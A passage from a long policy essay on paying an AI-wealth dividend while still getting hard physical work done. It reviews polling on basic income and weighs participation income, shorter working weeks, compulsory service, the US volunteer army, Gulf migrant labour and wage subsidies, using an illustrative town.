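Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income in June 2016 by 77% to 23%. The proposal left parliament to set the amount, but campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. The government warned of large tax rises and of low-paid people giving up work. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the opposition came from resentment of people who could work but don't, and how much from doubts about the cost.

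Many Europeans accept payments to non-workers in principle. In 2016 and 2017, the European Social Survey asked people about a basic income, which interviewers described as a monthly government payment to everyone, whether or not they worked. It would cover essential living costs, replace many other benefits and be funded by taxes. Rincon's *The Basic Income European Social Survey* reports majority support in seven of the first 18 countries. Support ranged from about a third in Norway and Switzerland to about four-fifths in Lithuania. It was higher among younger people and those who favoured other welfare reforms, according to Roosma and van Oorschot's *Public opinion on basic income* (2020).

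YouGov's *What do Britons think of universal basic income in 2024* (2024) found that 46% of Britons supported a basic income and 33% opposed it, a 13-point lead that was down from 20 points two years earlier. A Greater London Authority poll (2025) found 50% of Londoners in favour and 21% against, but only 31% thought the payment should cover all basic living costs. Half preferred a payment that covered only some of these costs, which would leave most people needing to work.

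Support also seems to depend on the reason for the payment. In 2019, Gallup and Northeastern University asked more than 10,000 people about a basic income as a way to support workers displaced by AI. About three-quarters of Britons and Canadians were in favour, while a slight majority of Americans were opposed. British support was much higher than in YouGov's poll five years later, perhaps because people don't blame workers for losing their jobs to machines. But the polls also used different questions, and a fifth of YouGov's respondents took neither side.

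### What Americans said about AI wealth in 2026

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found majority support among US adults for a proposal to share AI wealth. The survey polled 1,690 people on 18 and 19 June. Half read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and half read the same sentence with Bernie Sanders named. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Without his name, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans were in favour, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

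These figures are weak evidence of whether people would accept payments to the angler, because the question didn't mention a dividend or whether people who chose not to work would benefit. It also offered no "not sure" option, which probably inflated both support and opposition.

A question that did mention a dividend drew less enthusiasm. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults, who could choose any of seven policies they would ask for. Taxing AI companies and data centres to fund "an AI dividend payment to all Americans" came first with 39.9%, but given the margin of error of 3.1 points, it was practically tied with free retraining (37.3%) and easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%).

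Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans agreed that everyone should benefit directly. Cash from a tax on AI profits was the first choice in almost every group, though the youngest adults preferred ownership stakes and spending on retraining. Just Capital's announcement doesn't give the exact question or the sample size, so its results deserve less weight.

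When pollsters make people choose between cash and jobs, far more choose jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes a March survey of 6,594 people on what the government should prioritise to protect Americans from AI job losses. Creating "good-paying jobs" had 54% support, while giving people money directly "so they can meet their basic needs" had 17%. Another 15% wanted neither.

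In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology-policy think tank ITIF dismisses the whole document as Democratic Party messaging because the last slide ranks topics by how much they increase support for Democrats. That ranking is a good reason to distrust the commentary on the slides, but the jobs result is harder to dismiss. Trump voters chose jobs over cash by 51% to 13%, and Harris voters did so by 57% to 21%. The question's wording may still have exaggerated the gap, because a good-paying job is worth more than a payment for basic needs.

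| Pollster and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March | 6,594 | Jobs, direct income support, neither or not sure | 54% jobs, 17% income support |
| Verasight, 3–8 June | 1,000 | Tick any of seven policies | 39.9% ticked a dividend |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | 849 of 1,690 | Support or oppose a public fund with half of AI firms' stock | 69% support |

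People who like jobs programmes may also like public ownership. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) reports that in March, 65% of Americans favoured a federal job for anyone who wanted one, paid for by a tax on incomes above $200,000. Support rose to 75% when the tax applied only to incomes above $1 million.

Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that the most popular answer on ownership was for every citizen to own an equal share of the machines. Yet respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. Resentment of free riders should be weak when there is so little work to avoid, so respondents probably also value work for the dignity and purpose it gives. Even among young people and non-voters, fewer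 than 30% thought being free to pursue their interests would be good.

### Does it help to call the dividend a return on shared property?

Sanders presents his fund as a share of something the public helped to create. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports his argument that AI rests on publicly generated knowledge, and that Alaska and Norway already share national wealth. If voters agree, the money already belongs to the angler, and he owes no work in return.

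An older experiment suggests why this might persuade people. Fong and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to imagine dividing money with someone else. Participants disliked receiving more than a neighbour when they split the profit from an empty lot between their homes, but preferred to come out ahead when they divided a rebate with a salesperson. They minded getting more only if they were on friendly terms with the other person, so shared ownership may not help much once people who work resent those who could but don't.

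Alaska is the best real example of such payments. Its first dividend law, in 1980, would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982, and the state switched to equal payments. Alaskans soon became attached to them. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% rejected using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget, although dividends would have been paid first. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. Two years later, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after campaigning to restore it in full.

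Alaskans may be loyal to their dividend because they share ownership of the oil, but people also defend money they are used to receiving. The dividend is also too small to live on, so Alaskans rarely have to decide whether they mind paying people who don't work. To find out whether ownership changes people's minds, a pollster could describe the same $12,000 payment to two random groups, calling it a return on public shares for one and government support for the other. Verasight's split-sample poll didn't test this, because it varied only the senator's name.

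### What if people can see who still does the hard work?

Polls about AI wealth focus on companies and profits. In a town with a repair crew, people would also see some neighbours work through the night while others slept and received the same dividend. None of these experiments and surveys tests how seeing this would affect support for the dividend.

The research suggests people could react in two opposite ways. In the 1998 survey, Americans who thought there was plenty of opportunity to get ahead scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on support for redistribution than those who didn't. If the town advertises crew jobs for months and nobody applies, the angler's free time will look like a choice, and support may fall. But if 300 former clerks apply for every vacancy, people may see him as unlucky, even if he never wanted the job.

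Visibility could also help him. Neighbours who see him nursing his father, or clearing the storm drains without pay, may decide that he contributes. Alsobay and colleagues found that being able to see other players' earnings was one of the features that best predicted how punishment affected a group, but most of these features worked in combination, so it is risky to predict how a whole town would react.

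The way the town funds the dividend would affect what the plumber could lose by voting against it. If machine owners pay for it, abolishing it would cost her and the angler $12,000 each. Under the 50% wage tax described earlier, abolishing both the tax and the dividend would leave her $8,000 better off, so she would gain money by punishing the angler. Even if abolition would lose her money, a single vote rarely decides an election, so she can vote out of anger with little risk to her income.

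The crew could not vote out the dividend alone. Even all of the roughly 190 full-time workers the town might need for physical work would be less than 4% of its 5,000 adults, so they would have to win over other voters or threaten to strike.

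## How else could the remaining work be done?

If the repair crew threatened to strike, the town could raise the crew's pay and add the cost to water bills. If it wanted something cheaper or fairer, it could pay the dividend only to people who contribute, shorten the crew's week, make everyone serve on the crew for a while, hire workers from abroad who get no dividend, or subsidise the job out of taxes.

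### Paying only people who contribute

The British economist Tony Atkinson proposed a participation income, a payment without a means test for everyone who takes part in society in an approved way. *The Case for a Participation Income* (Atkinson, 1996) presented it as an addition to social insurance, which many supporters of a basic income wanted to replace. He thought voters were unlikely to accept an income with no conditions. Atkinson (2015) still listed it among his proposals for reducing inequality, with a return to stronger social insurance as the alternative.

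His definition of taking part was broad. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, quote his list, which covers employees, the self-employed, people who are sick or disabled, and unemployed people who are available for work. It also covers people in approved education or training, approved volunteers, and anyone caring for young, elderly or disabled dependants.

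Of Atkinson's criteria, only the requirement to be available for work could send the angler to the repair crew, and he could avoid it by signing up for a course. Malcolm Torry calculated that the criteria would exclude 1.2% of the UK's population, according to the Citizen's Income Trust, which promotes unconditional payments. At that rate, they would exclude 60 people in a town of 5,000 adults. Some of those people might be poor pipefitters, and the rest could qualify by volunteering at a museum instead of joining the crew.

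Supporters of a participation income see other benefits. Pérez‐Muñoz, in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, argues that people receiving one would do more to meet neglected social needs than people with a basic income, who would help only if they chose to. McGann and Murphy, in *Income Support in an Eco-Social State*, want to reward care and environmental work. A basic income does not reward this work, because it pays people the same amount whether or not they do it.

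A town could shorten the list of qualifying activities to repair, cleaning and care. That might fill the jobs, but it would turn the dividend into workfare, meaning benefits that people must work for. De Wispelaere and Stirton argue that every version of the scheme faces a three-way choice. If officials check loosely, it effectively becomes a basic income. If they count only a few activities, it becomes workfare. If they count many activities and check them all strictly, it becomes very expensive and intrusive.

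The rules are hard to write, too. De Wispelaere and Stirton consider a requirement of ten hours a week of employment, study, charity work or care for a parent, child or spouse. Anyone can understand it, but it leaves out a man who looks after his neighbour, and it invites people to set up sham charities. A rule that accepts any "socially valued activity" avoids these problems by letting officials decide what society values. A complete list of approved activities would be so long that hardly anyone could use it. Employers and colleges keep records that officials could check, but nobody keeps records of care at home, so officials would have to inspect people's houses or trust what people told them.

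Georgia gives some idea of what a work requirement costs to run. In 2023 the state began requiring some people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to work or do something similar, such as vocational training. GAO's *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, put the state's administrative spending at $54.2 million between October 2020 and March 2025. Georgia spent only $26.1 million on medical care, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Federal report on Georgia suggests implementing Medicaid work rules will be expensive*. The scheme had 7,463 people enrolled in May 2025, though the state had expected 25,000 in the first year.

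That is about $7,300 in administration for each person enrolled. An established scheme would cost less, because much of the money paid for setting up new systems and, Newsday reports, some paid for duplicate technology and training while the state fought the federal government in court. A cash dividend would also attract far more applicants than insurance that healthy people may not think they need.

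The same idea is about to spread across the United States. From 2027, many adults who want Medicaid will have to show 80 hours a month of work, classes or community service. In November 2026 the Trump administration offered states an extra six months, until the end of June 2027, before they had to enforce the rule (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). Emory University cites an estimate that 92% of working-age adults on Medicaid already work or report a reason why they can't, such as illness, caregiving or study. It also cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that about 5 million people will lose coverage over a decade, with no meaningful rise in employment.

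When almost everyone qualifies for the dividend, even a fairly accurate check rejects mostly people who qualify. Suppose 60 of the town's 5,000 adults contribute nothing. If officials reject 54 of them and wrongly reject 5% of the other 4,940, or 247 people, more than four in five of those rejected have contributed. If the checks cost $300 per adult, the town spends $1.5 million a year to withhold $648,000 from people who haven't contributed.

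The burden therefore falls on people whose contribution is real but hard to prove, such as a daughter who does the night-time care. Better records might help. According to the Citizen's Income Trust, Andy Haldane, then chief economist at the Bank of England, suggested a basic income that people would earn by volunteering, with their hours logged in a digital "passport". The passport would work for a shift at a food bank but not for a night at home with a sick parent.

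A defender could answer that the condition is there to keep voters' support, even if it fills no jobs. Judging by the polls, many people are wary of paying those who could work but don't, and a light check might be a reasonable concession for a secure dividend. De Wispelaere and Stirton doubt that the compromise would hold, because its supporters would start to disagree once someone had to decide how strict to be. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks a participation income could be as oppressive as the worst labour exchange, or could give people credit for good things they would do anyway. Neither version adds many workers, since the first produces reluctant ones and the second requires nothing new.

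### Shorter weeks

Some critics of basic income would rather share the work than the money. Mian (2016), in *Basic income is a terrible, inequitable solution to technological disruption*, argues that if technology destroys many jobs, a basic income will leave one group dependent on the kindness of another. He expects the dependent group to include disproportionately many recent immigrants and people from poor families. He would give up some of the gains from technology to spread jobs more widely.

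Mian was worried about too few jobs, but a shorter week could also help when there are too few applicants. A former clerk who couldn't face forty hours a week in a trench might manage twenty. But someone else has to work every hour the existing crew gives up.

The Svartedalens care home in Gothenburg, Sweden, tested shorter shifts for almost two years, until February 2017. Its nurses, whose job involves a lot of lifting and washing, worked six hours a day instead of eight for the same pay. The Independent reports that 68 nurses took part and that the city had to employ 17 more staff. If everyone worked full shifts, the original nurses worked a total of 136 fewer hours a day, and the 17 recruits, on six-hour shifts, would have covered 102 of those hours.

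The BBC's *What really happened when Swedes tried six-hour days?* reports that the nurses took less sick leave than before and felt healthier, and that they organised 85% more activities for residents in the first 18 months. Researchers also followed staff at a similar home who kept their normal hours. But the trial covered only one home, and its nurses knew that good results might help them keep their shorter day, which could have affected how healthy they said they felt.

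The Irish Times' *How the six-hour working day can actually save money* puts the cost of the extra staff at about 12 million kronor (€1.25 million). Positive News' *Sweden* gives 9.8 million kronor and a 22% rise in gross costs. Taxpayers funded the experiment, which benefited the nurses and residents. The city returned to eight-hour shifts when the money ran out, and its politicians judged that extending the scheme to the whole municipality would cost too much.

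South Cambridgeshire District Council in England adopted a four-day week permanently. Staff must do all of their work in about 80% of their hours, for full pay. The University of Salford, which helped analyse the scheme, reports that 21 of the 24 services it monitored improved or stayed the same. The BBC's *Four-day week a success, claims council* gives the council's own figures, including a rise of more than 120% in job applicants and yearly savings of £399,263 from using fewer agency workers. The leader of the Conservative opposition said residents were unhappy with the service.

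Unlike most four-day weeks, this one included manual workers. The council's bin crews joined in September 2023 and moved their rounds to Tuesday to Friday. A bin round has a fixed number of streets, so a council can plan routes that fit into four days. Repair crews would need more people to cover the same hours, because they can't plan when bursts happen. The jump in applicants might also shrink if every employer offered a four-day week, since part of the attraction is that other employers don't.

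The American novelist Edward Bellamy imagined shorter hours as the main reward for hard jobs. In *Looking Backward* (1888), set in the Boston of 2000, everyone receives the same income. If too few people volunteer for a trade, the government shortens its working day until enough do. The day can be as short as ten minutes for a very unpleasant job, and if nobody wants the job even then, it remains undone.

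Whether this costs more than extra pay depends on how much people's tastes differ. In the earlier example of hard jobs, a full-time job that lowers well-being by 0.8 pays $73,500 when the dividend is $60,000. The table shows what happens if the town splits each job between two people, assuming half the hours are half as unpleasant.

| | One full-time worker | Two half-time workers together |
|---|---|---|
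| Everyone minds the work equally | $73,500 | $59,000 |
| People mind it to different degrees, and the town needs 40% of adults full-time | $73,500 | $147,100 |

If everyone dislikes the work equally, splitting each full-time job in two saves money, because a full-time worker values the second half of the pay less than the first. But if some people dislike it more than others, the town has to recruit 80% of adults instead of 40%, including many who hate the work, and pay everyone enough to attract the most reluctant recruit.

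Short shifts also lose a larger share of their time to travel and setup. If these take a crew an hour each day, an eight-hour shift leaves seven hours for work and a four-hour shift leaves three. With four-hour shifts, the town would need 2.3 times as many people and would have to train them all. Former clerks might fill the extra jobs, and rested workers may have fewer accidents, but the training makes short shifts better suited to cleaning and care than to skilled repairs.

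### A shared duty to do some of the work

In Bellamy's Boston, everyone had to serve in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45, starting with three years as a common labourer. The state imprisoned anyone who persistently refused. Other writers have looked for ways to share wealth without imprisoning people who refuse to work.

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer devoted a chapter of *Spheres of Justice* (1983) to hard work, meaning work that is harsh and difficult to endure. He thought a society should distribute it as carefully as it distributes good things, because otherwise it falls on people whom everyone else looks down on. His remedies varied with the job, and he didn't think there was any neat solution. He thought citizens should share the danger of fighting a war, but that it was better to make mines safer than to conscript miners. He admired the kibbutz, an Israeli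 communal settlement, where members took turns in the kitchen, and a San Francisco garbage company owned by its collectors. He also wanted everyone to do some of their own dirty work at home.

Gourevitch, whose criticism of basic income was discussed earlier, proposes that everyone do a share of the necessary labour in a democratically planned economy. He hopes people would accept this as a duty without being forced. If one person stopped, others would step in, and with so many people sharing the work, an eight-hour day might shrink to four hours. He also thinks doing your share would make you freer, because your work would help other people develop their talents.

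Goodwill may run out. Gourevitch criticises incentives for depending on people's changeable preferences, but a sense of duty can change too. He could reply that people hold one another to a shared norm, as the students did in the public goods experiment. But he does not say how planners would decide who unblocks the sewers.

The Fabian Society's *Earning a basic income* suggests that people earn a basic income through a period of national service in jobs that are short of workers, such as fruit picking and care home work. The income would start straight after the service, rather like a pension, and a 40-year-old who had just lost a job could sign up too.

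Suppose people in the town are adults for 60 years on average, so about 83 of its 5,000 adults start such service each year. The town needs about 190 full-time workers for its physical work, so each person would have to serve for about two and a quarter years. If the town needed ten times as much work, each would serve for more than 22 years, which is close to what Bellamy proposed. Six months of training would add to either figure.

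Compulsory service would easily fill simple jobs, but it would be much worse at producing good pipefitters, since people would leave soon after learning the trade. The burden would also be shared equally only if the rich couldn't avoid serving.

### What happened when the United States ended the draft

The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and used pay to recruit them instead. A commission led by Thomas Gates, a former defence secretary, had recommended the change to President Richard Nixon in 1970. Its members included the economists Milton Friedman and Alan Greenspan.

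The commission argued that conscription is a hidden tax. A government that drafts people can pay them less than it would take to attract volunteers, and the difference is a tax on the conscripts, collected as labour. The budget therefore understates the army's cost to the country, which is at least as high as that of a volunteer army.

Suppose the town drafts 190 people for the crew at $20,000 a year, when it would have to offer $50,000 to get volunteers. Each conscript loses $30,000 a year, for a total of $5.7 million. If the town paid the full wage and taxed its 5,000 adults equally for the difference, each would pay $1,140 a year.

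A draft also picks people without regard to how much they mind the work. In the earlier example, five people wanted $1,000, $3,000, $6,000, $10,000 and $20,000 extra to do a dangerous job. If the town needs two of them and offers $3,000, the two who mind least come forward, and their combined hardship is worth $4,000. If it draws two names at random, their combined hardship averages $16,000. The commission added that low pay encourages an army to waste people's time, and that conscripts leave after a short term, so the army must constantly train new ones.

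Congress raised pay before the draft ended. A new recruit's basic pay rose from about $134 a month in early 1971 to $288 in January 1972. The volunteer force lasted, but it struggled when military pay later fell behind civilian pay. In the 1979 fiscal year, all four services missed their recruiting targets. In 1980 only about 54% of the Army's new recruits had finished high school.

Congress then raised military pay by 11.7% in 1980 and 14.3% in 1981, and by 1986 about nine in ten Army recruits had finished high school. The raises weren't the only cause, because high unemployment in the early 1980s also made the Army more attractive. In 2022, the Army fell about 15,000 short of its target of 60,000 recruits. In 2025, when pay for the most junior ranks rose by 14.5%, it met its target of 61,000 ahead of schedule, but it had also set up courses to help applicants reach its standards.

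Critics had warned that a volunteer army would draw on people with the fewest other choices. The commission expected about 15% of enlisted men to be Black, barely more than under a draft. By 1981 the share was about 22% across the services and about a third in the Army. But the draft had been unequal. During the Vietnam War, the government drafted roughly 2.2 million of the about 27 million American men who reached draft age, and many students avoided service with college deferments. In recent decades, most recruits have come from middle-income neighbourhoods, and the richest and poorest areas have both been under-represented.

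The American volunteer army is good evidence that pay can fill a dangerous job without compulsion, as long as the pay keeps up with what people could earn elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that this would work alongside a generous dividend, because the young men who signed up had no income to fall back on. The Army can also hold recruits to a contract for years and prosecute deserters, which the water company can't do.

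### Bringing in workers who get no dividend

A town could also hire people who can't claim the dividend and would therefore work for much less. The Arab states of the Gulf have done this on a large scale with oil money, which they share mainly through well-paid government jobs, free healthcare and education, housing support, cheap fuel and electricity, and little or no personal income tax. Cash payments are less common. In 2011 Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for more than a year, and since 2017 Saudi Arabia has paid poorer households a means-tested allowance. None of these states pays a regular dividend to all its citizens.

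In the Gulf states, foreigners do most of the building, cleaning, driving and domestic work. They made up 44% of Saudi Arabia's population in 2024, about 70% of Kuwait's and almost nine-tenths of Qatar's. In Kuwait they hold around 95% of private-sector jobs, while the state employs about four in five working citizens. Saudi Arabia has pushed employers hard to hire its own citizens, but foreigners still held about four-fifths of private-sector jobs in 2025.

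The arrangement fills the jobs, but migrants bear most of the burden through a sponsorship system known as kafala, which ties a worker's right to live in the country to one employer. Traditionally, a worker needed that employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country, and anyone who walked out risked arrest and deportation. Many migrants also arrive in debt to recruiters. Unlike the miner in Adam Smith's theory, a builder who can't quit doesn't have to be paid extra for the heat or the danger.

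Several governments have loosened these rules. In 2020 Qatar stopped requiring most workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus allowances for food and housing if the employer didn't provide them. Saudi Arabia made it easier to change jobs in 2021 and announced the end of the sponsorship system in 2025, though human rights groups doubt that practice has changed as much as the law. Kuwait, by contrast, has since July 2025 required foreign workers in its private sector to have a permit, approved by their employer, to leave the country.

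An earlier reform in the United Arab Emirates shows how much pay can depend on the freedom to change employers. From 2011, workers there could switch jobs at the end of a contract without their employer's consent. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that this raised the earnings of migrants already in the country, and fewer of them went home. But firms then hired fewer new migrants and paid them less.

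Walzer rejected such arrangements. He compared guest workers to the foreign residents of ancient Athens, who worked in the city but could never become citizens, and argued that a democracy must offer the people it admits a path to citizenship. Defenders of migration reply that the workers gain too, since many earn several times what they could at home and send much of it to their families. The economist Glen Weyl has argued that the Gulf states do more per citizen to reduce global inequality than rich democracies do, because they admit so many poor workers. A country could partly reconcile the two positions by letting migrants come and also letting them change jobs, join unions and eventually settle. But once they settled, they would have a claim to the dividend and could also refuse the work.

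The Gulf is also a poor model for sharing AI wealth for other reasons. Its citizens mostly still have jobs, so their experience is little evidence of how people would live on a dividend without working. Its governments own the oil, while AI profits go mainly to private companies in a few countries. Its populations are also small. If Americans gave up all physical jobs, which Kording and Marinescu put at about 30% of the total, filling those jobs would take almost 50 million foreign workers. If AI made most of the world rich enough to pay dividends, there would be fewer poor countries for those workers to come from.

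Some workers might never have to travel. An operator in Manila could one day steer a robot that cleans a flat in Chicago, without needing a visa. Remote operators would keep their own country's rights and protections, but they would still have no share in the dividend of the country where the robot works.

### Subsidising work for its social value

The United Arab Emirates also tops up the wages of its citizens who take private-sector jobs, through a programme called Nafis. A town could do the same for its repair crew. This would affect recruitment as higher pay would, but taxpayers would cover the cost instead of water customers. A subsidy of $10,000 for each of 190 workers would cost $1.9 million a year, or $380 per adult. But if 150 of them would have done the job anyway, the town would be paying $47,500 for each additional worker.

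Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, set out when a subsidy of this kind makes sense. They imagine a planner who wants the highest total well-being and can decide who works. Each person should work up to the point where

w · F · u′(c) = v′(1 − ℓ).

The left side is the value of what another hour of work produces. Here w is the person's productivity, F is the output added by an extra unit of effective labour, and u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar of consumption. The right side is the value of another hour of free time to someone who already works a share ℓ of their time. As a society gets richer, an extra dollar is worth less, so people should work less, and those whose work produces the least should stop first.

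By this reasoning, welfare systems that push the least productive people into jobs are pushing the wrong people, which is another argument against tying the dividend to work. It also suggests that the plumber should keep working longer than the clerk, because a repaired main is worth a great deal and software can do the clerk's work. But the planner would give her the same income as everyone else, so she would be worse off than neighbours who don't work. Korinek and Juelfs call this an ideal that ignores incentives, and no real town could expect her to accept it.

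People choose the right amount of work for themselves in this model unless, as in the earlier argument about work requirements, their work has benefits that they overlook. Some of these benefits go to other people, since jobs may make politics more stable. Others go to workers who underestimate them, such as a lonely man who turns down a job that would make him happier. The ideal subsidy is

s = [ᾱx̄′(ā) + αx′(a) − α̂x′(â)] / u′(c).

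The first term in the brackets is how much an extra hour of work benefits other people, the second is how much it benefits the worker apart from pay, and the third is how much of the second the worker expects. The formula divides the total by the value of an extra dollar. If well-being follows the logarithm of consumption, an hour of work that should get a $2 subsidy when people live on $40,000 should get $4 when they live on $80,000. If work does overlooked harm, such as adding to traffic jams or drawing people away from their families, the subsidy becomes a tax.

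A job doesn't qualify for public money just because it is unpleasant or hard to fill. Customers benefit from a repaired main and pay for it, so the price already covers most of its value. Clearing a storm drain protects a whole street, including neighbours who would never contribute, which is a reason to pay for it out of taxes. Care falls in between. A subsidy for carers' wages would help the disabled man from the earlier example, but it would also cut the bills of wealthy people who could easily pay. Giving him a larger care allowance would target the money better.

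Korinek and Juelfs see two problems with subsidies or requirements meant to capture the social value of work. People disagree about what that value is, so some would be imposing their view of a good life on others. There may also be better ways to provide the same benefits. Losing a job often harms people's health and family life, but retirement on average makes people happier, perhaps because society respects it and has customs built around it. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that once machines can replace workers cheaply, it would be better to create new customs and institutions than to keep people in jobs. They accept that, until then, governments may want to support jobs for people who want them.

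They also expect unconditional payments to raise wages and improve conditions for people who still work. As in the earlier example of hard jobs, the dividend would make the crew more expensive, which is the problem the subsidy was supposed to solve.

A subsidy for work in general could make it harder to recruit people for the remaining work. Korinek and Juelfs describe a rule that would require companies to hire a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. They point out that companies would want to offer enjoyable jobs, because people would accept lower pay for them. An AI company could meet its quota with hosts, gardeners and museum guides, and the crew would have to compete with those jobs for recruits.
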